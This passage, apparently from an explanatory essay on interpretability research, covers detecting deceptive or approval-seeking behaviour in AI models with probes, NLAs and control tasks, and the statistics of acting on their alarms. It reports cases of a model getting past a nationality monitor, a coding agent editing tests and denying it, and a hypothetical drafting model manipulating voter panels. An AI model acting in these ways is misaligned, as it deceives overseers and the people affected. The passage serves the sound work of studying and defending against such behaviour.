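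Smith and colleagues discuss a model that comes quite close to this case. Other researchers had trained it to summarise loan applications for a second copy of the model, which made the decision. The training data rewarded favouring certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically. It may have planned to get information past the monitor, or it may have acquired a reflex of writing harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues expect the reflex, because the training was so narrow, but they think it would take a proper investigation to find out. Until someone does this, nobody knows whether a good deception detector should flag the model.

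Another problem is that a model may treat a test scenario as fiction. One well-known honesty test casts the model as a US Secret Service agent who guards a facility under the White House and has a reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered by describing its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing a novel. When asked what job the person who wrote such prompts probably had, it very often named an AI researcher. The test scores the answer as dishonest, but a novelist who writes a lying character isn't lying to anyone. A drafting model might similarly treat an invented citizens' panel as an exercise in writing for an audience. Its drafts would then be poor examples of exploitation, and a probe trained on them might detect the writing exercise instead. Using opinions from real panels should reduce the problem, although asking the model whether a panel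 seems realistic may itself make it doubt the panel.

Prompts can also change what a model believes, which complicates the proposed measure of override. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from a different developer. It was very hard to talk Gemini out of this, although it dropped roles that the prompt presented as pretence. They think the prompt changed its belief about itself, so that calling itself Qwen wasn't a lie. If a drafting model rates the plain clause higher when no panel is involved and then writes the soothing one for a worried panel, it may have acted against its own assessment, or reading the panel's opinions may have changed that assessment. Asking the model to rate the clauses again, with the panel's opinions in the prompt but no vote or drafting task, would help to separate these explanations.

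Researchers can try to get around the labelling problem by planting a belief with invented documents, but they still have to check that the belief took hold, using the same questions and comparisons they would use for any other belief. Smith and colleagues cite a study in which planting sometimes failed, more often when the belief was implausible. The contrastive SDF team checked its method on models whose loyalties it had trained. That check is useful, but what those models really wanted is open to the same doubts.

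Labels can also come from the chain of thought. When a model writes that it will use an empty phrase to win the vote, few people would dispute the label. But if every positive example contains such a sentence, a probe can score perfectly by detecting the sentence, and researchers won't learn how well the probe works when the model doesn't write down its intent.

Smith and colleagues find more promise in models that act as well as talk, because an action can contradict a statement. If a coding agent edits the tests and then denies it, the edits are evidence against the denial. A drafting model only produces text, so researchers would have to give it an action to take, such as deciding for each clause whether to request an outside expert's review before the vote. If it praised all its clauses equally but requested reviews mainly for the plain ones, its praise for the soothing ones would be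 hard to believe. Researchers would still need to follow up, because the model might have judged that only demanding clauses benefit from expert advice.

The labelling problem doesn't show that detectors fail. Smith and colleagues say that a probe trained on simple lies may turn out to work on strategic ones, but that nobody can yet demonstrate it. Some uses of a probe also don't require a label for every draft. Researchers who compare voting panels with non-voting ones need only a difference between conditions that ought to change the reading, and that kind of check is much easier to pass than people might expect.

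### When the measures disagree

Anthropic measured evaluation awareness in Mythos 5 in three ways. The first two used activations at 300 tokens of the model's own text in each transcript. One score was a composite of three linear probes, and the other was the share of those tokens whose NLA description mentioned a test. For the third measure, which used no activations, researchers asked the model at the end of the transcript how likely it was that the whole transcript was artificial, and averaged three answers.

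All three measures passed the same sanity checks. They were higher on tests than on real work by Anthropic's staff, and they rose with how suspicious another model rated the scenario on a scale of one to ten. A request to explain the research on money and happiness was rated lowest, and a request to procure weapons-grade nuclear material was rated near the top. All three were also weakly related to how often the model said it suspected a test. But the measures were only weakly correlated with one another across transcripts.

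Some of Anthropic's most realistic tests started from real coding sessions. According to the probes, the model showed about as much awareness in these tests as in real use, but according to the NLA and the follow-up question, it showed markedly more. A developer with only the probes would have thought the tests had become almost indistinguishable from real work.

Anthropic says that the measures may capture different aspects of awareness, or that some of them may be noisy or biased. Both explanations could be partly right.

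A small calculation shows how measures can pass the checks and still disagree. Suppose that there is a single true level of awareness, and that two measures correlate with it at $r_1$ and $r_2$, with independent errors. Their correlation with each other is then

$$r_{12} = r_1 r_2.$$

A measure that is nearly useless for judging one clause can still provide good evidence that training changed the model. Suppose $r_{12}$ were 0.2 (an invented figure) and the measures were equally good. Each would then correlate with the truth at about 0.45 and share only a fifth of its variation. Suppose also that a developer used such a measure of vote-seeking on drafts from before and after training on votes, and that training raised the true level by half a standard deviation. One draft from after training would score higher than one from before only about 56% of the time. With 400 drafts from each period,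 though, the difference between the averages would be about three times its standard error.

Averaging removes only random error. If the measure also rises with politeness, and training made the drafts more polite, averaging over 400 drafts will give a precise but biased estimate. A likely example is one of the three directions in the Mythos 5 system card, which came from subtracting the activations for an ordinary conversation from those for a simulated test. Outside researchers found that steering with this direction may also make a model more friendly and conversational, and Anthropic saw signs of the same effect in its own experiments. A direction built by contrasting "writing a clause for voters" with "writing a clause" would probably also reflect a good deal of warmth.

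NLAs add their own errors because they can fluently describe things that aren't there. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that after the first stage of training, in which an NLA learns from another model's summaries of the text, it typically explains 30 to 40% of the variation between activations. That is about half of what the finished NLAs explain, so a description that only summarises the text can already get much of the score of a finished NLA's description.

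*How robust are natural language autoencoders* examines this starting point by comparing NLAs prepared on plausible guesses with NLAs prepared on deliberately bad ones, such as the claim that a baking recipe is about dogs. It does not call the bad guesses false, because nobody has an independent record of what the network was computing. The problem for a drafting model is that "the assistant is trying to win over anxious voters" is a plausible guess about almost any clause written for anxious voters.

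Researchers can partly check a description by editing it and steering the model with the change. When Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", the NLA description of its activations at the line break mentioned the rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description and steered the model with the difference between the two versions, as they had in the odd-number experiment. The steering worked about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house". Some results were strange, such as a line about the hunger of "a mouse in a house of a cat". The description had evidently captured something that influenced the rhyme, but not the whole plan.

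Researchers could apply the same edit to a clause by replacing "reassure worried voters" in the description with "state the duty precisely" and checking whether the phrase about an unfair share disappears. If it disappears half the time, that is decent evidence of influence. If it never does, the result would prove little, because the description may be false or the NLA may have read the wrong layer. These tools can always miss something. The SAEs, for example, failed to find the grader awareness in Mythos 5 that probes and NLAs both detected.

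### Is the probe reading the model or the text?

Probes don't invent sentences, but they can easily learn the wrong thing. One way to measure how much a probe could have learned by memorising is to train it on a *control task*, whose labels are deliberately meaningless.

Suppose researchers have 30 panels, with 20 clauses for each, and want to train a probe to detect whether a panel is worried. As a check, they toss a coin for each panel, label all its clauses "heads" or "tails", and train the same kind of probe to predict those labels, using 15 clauses from each panel for training and five for testing. The labels are random, but every prompt contains the panel's opinions, so the probe can learn to recognise each panel and output its label. If this probe scores 93% and the worry probe scores 96% (both figures are invented), only three points of the worry probe's score reflect more than the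 ability to recognise panels.

Keeping whole panels out of the training set removes this advantage. The coin-toss probe must then fall to about 50% on those panels, because its training data contains no information about their tosses. The worry probe's score on the same panels is the one worth reporting. A control task is therefore most useful for detecting leaks between the training and test sets. If the coin-toss probe does better than chance on supposedly new panels, the split is faulty.

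A probe that passes can still be detecting only surface features of the text. Comparing it with a classifier that sees only the text helps test for this, but the probe could do better even if it detects nothing deeper. A probe on a large model's activations can use what that model has learned about language, including how to recognise a soothing phrase, and the classifier may have learned less.

A better comparison would use a second model of similar ability, such as the copy of the drafting model saved before it was trained on votes. Researchers could run the same prompts and clauses through that copy and fit the same kind of probe to its activations. If both probes find the soothing clauses equally well, they are probably detecting something that any competent reader would notice. If only the probe on the vote-trained model succeeds, the difference must come from what training changed.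 That result still wouldn't be evidence of vote-seeking, but it would rule out many ordinary explanations.

Whatever baseline researchers choose, a probe applied to a finished clause can't show whether the model chose those words or a researcher supplied them. A standard language model computes its activations only from the text so far, so they would be identical if a person had typed the same clause after the same prompt. The probe measures how the model interprets the text. To learn why the model wrote a phrase, researchers have to look at what came before it, including any written reasoning, and test whether changes make the phrase less likely.

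Researchers can use this limit to test the probe on drafts whose origin they know. They could ask ethicists to write clauses for the same panels, tell them that no vote will follow, and run the clauses through the drafting model. If the probe flags 20% of them, it is reacting to wording that honest authors also use. Honest authors can also write empty phrases, so experts should still judge the clauses on their merits. But the test gives a rough false-alarm rate without requiring knowledge of the drafting model's goals.

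### What partial evidence is worth

Despite these weaknesses, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues for looking inside models. He says this could let developers find dangerous knowledge and block *jailbreaks* (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) systematically, instead of discovering them one at a time. He adds that opacity keeps AI out of high-stakes uses because nobody can fully set the limits of its behaviour.

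The argument is even stronger for a drafting model, because seeking approval changes its clauses only where the ratifiers make mistakes, and by then the panel may have adopted something bad. Any warning before the drafts go wrong therefore has to come from something other than the drafts. A capable model can also say whatever its judges want to hear, but it seems harder for it to disguise the computation that produced the words.

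The usual objection is that this holds outside methods to a standard that inside methods don't meet either. Behaviour can mislead, but a feature can also have the wrong label, and a reconstruction can leave out a third of the activation. Outside methods also now go beyond asking a model whether it has a hidden aim. On AuditBench, the best tools used only inputs and outputs.

Proving that something is absent is especially hard. An investigator who finds no sign of vote-seeking has to ask how much of the network the tools covered. There may also be no single thing to find, because a regular pattern of behaviour needn't have one internal cause. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays a discovered attack, in which one piece moves aside to open a line for another. An opponent can learn to expect this, yet the program may have no component for discovered attacks,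 because each one comes from a fresh search for good moves. Smith and colleagues don't think that language models work by this exact mechanism, but a drafting model might similarly favour pleasing clauses through thousands of small preferences about wording.

Neel Nanda, who co-wrote that paper, runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind that has changed direction partly for such reasons. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to problems on which researchers can measure progress with a *proxy task*, a concrete test that stands in for the real goal. It recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the chain of thought, and designing something more complicated only when those fail. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cites Anthropic's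 work on evaluation awareness in a Claude Sonnet model, where simple steering worked better than complex methods.

The dispute is mostly about how much to rely on internal readings, not whether to use them. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda calls himself "a big convert to probes", a technique he describes as simple and boring. He also says that confidence in a system's safety will need a portfolio of different methods.

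*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that researchers who adopt the pragmatic programme do the extra work of looking inside a model, then have to beat black-box methods that don't require that work. As a result, it says, the research that survives will be whatever wins this comparison, even if it produces no understanding. The essay is equally critical of NLAs, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the describing model may hallucinate the thoughts that the investigator is trying to monitor. It argues that researchers should choose between understanding the model and improving the measured result.

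The critic is partly right about value proposals. If the proxy task is to predict which clauses contain soothing phrases, a text classifier will probably win, and a developer who drops the probes as a result will lose the only tools that bear on why the phrases are there. The developer can avoid this by choosing a proxy task that depends on the cause. One candidate is telling apart two copies of the model with different planted beliefs about panels, which no text classifier can do. It would still be worth trying the simple methods first, since finding "this should win them over" in the model's written reasoning doesn't require an NLA.

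An unreliable tool can also add a good deal to other evidence if it makes different mistakes. Weak correlation between measures is then less discouraging, because two measures that always agreed would be no better than one. But weak correlation is a good sign only if both measures track the truth to some extent and disagree because their errors are separate. They will also disagree if one is mostly noise. Telling these cases apart requires labelled drafts, so the labelling problem applies here too.

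### From a reading to a decision

How ratifiers should respond when a probe flags a clause depends on how common exploitation is as well as how good the probe is. The figures in this example are invented.

Suppose 10% of drafts are exploitative, and in testing the probe catches 80% of them and raises a false alarm on 5% of sound drafts. Out of 1,000 drafts, 100 are exploitative and the probe catches 80. Of the 900 sound drafts, 45 also set off an alarm. So 80 of the 125 alarms are correct, or 64%. The other 875 drafts pass, and 20 of them are exploitative, or 2.3%.

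The developer then uses the probe with a new kind of panel, and it gets worse. It now catches 40% of exploitative drafts and raises a false alarm on 15% of sound ones:

| | As tested | New setting |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitative drafts caught, out of 100 | 80 | 40 |
| False alarms, out of 900 sound drafts | 45 | 135 |
| Chance that an alarm is right | 64% | 23% |
| Exploitative share of cleared drafts | 2.3% | 7.3% |

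A quicker way to get the same result is to multiply odds. Before any reading, the odds that a draft is exploitative are 1 to 9. An alarm multiplies them by the catch rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which is 16 in the first setting and about 2.7 in the second:

$$\frac{1}{9} \times \frac{0.80}{0.05} = \frac{16}{9}, \qquad \frac{1}{9} \times \frac{0.40}{0.15} \approx \frac{2.7}{9}.$$

How common exploitative drafts are matters as much as how good the probe is. If only 1% of drafts were exploitative, an alarm from the good probe would be correct about 14% of the time.

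Whether an alarm justifies a redraft depends on what redrafting does to clauses that were fine. Replacing the soothing draft B with the plain draft A gained two points of merit. Say that redrafting a sound clause loses one point on average, because it removes explanations that the panel needed. If $p$ is the chance that the alarm is right, the expected change is

$$2p - (1 - p) = 3p - 1,$$

so a redraft pays when $p$ is above one third. At 64% it gains about 0.9 points, and the developer should ask for one. The ratifiers could see both versions with a note on what changed. An alarm that is wrong more than a third of the time is still no basis for withdrawing the model or telling the public that it manipulates panels.

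If only 23% of alarms are correct, automatic redrafting would lose about 0.3 points per alarm, so the sensible response is an independent check. An outside expert could read the clause without knowing about the alarm, or the developer could have the AI adviser work through some cases with and without the phrase. Checking only the 175 flagged clauses out of 1,000 is much less work than checking them all, but it would find only 40 of the 100 exploitative ones.

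When the probe performs as it did in testing, a cleared draft's chance of being exploitative falls from 10% to 2.3%, and the draft needs no special action. In the new setting, the chance falls only to 7.3%, so ratifiers should scrutinize the draft as closely as if nobody had run the probe, and the developer shouldn't advertise that it passed.

A second instrument may help. Suppose the developer adds an NLA-based reading that is as weak as the probe, catching 40% of exploitative drafts and falsely flagging 15% of the others. If its errors are independent of the probe's, a draft flagged by both has a 44% chance of being exploitative, which is enough to justify a redraft. If the two always make the same mistakes, for example because both respond to warm wording, the chance stays at 23%. Even with independent errors, both instruments would flag only 16 of the 100 exploitative drafts, so requiring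 agreement can help the developer choose which drafts to change but would miss most of the exploitative ones.

The developer also has to know which column of the table applies, and can't tell from the number of alarms alone. The probe flags 12.5% of drafts in the first column, but a probe would flag the same share if no drafts were exploitative and it wrongly flagged 12.5% of sound ones. Experts therefore have to examine a random sample of the drafts that the probe cleared. In a sample of 200, they should find about five exploitative drafts if the probe works as it did in testing, and about 15 if it has deteriorated as in the second column. Their judgements will be disputable, for the same reasons that labels are scarce, so at least two experts should work separately and report how often they disagree.

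The developer should repeat this check whenever the model, the panels or the drafting instructions change. It should also keep the readings out of the model's reward, since training a model against a detector can make the detector unreliable.
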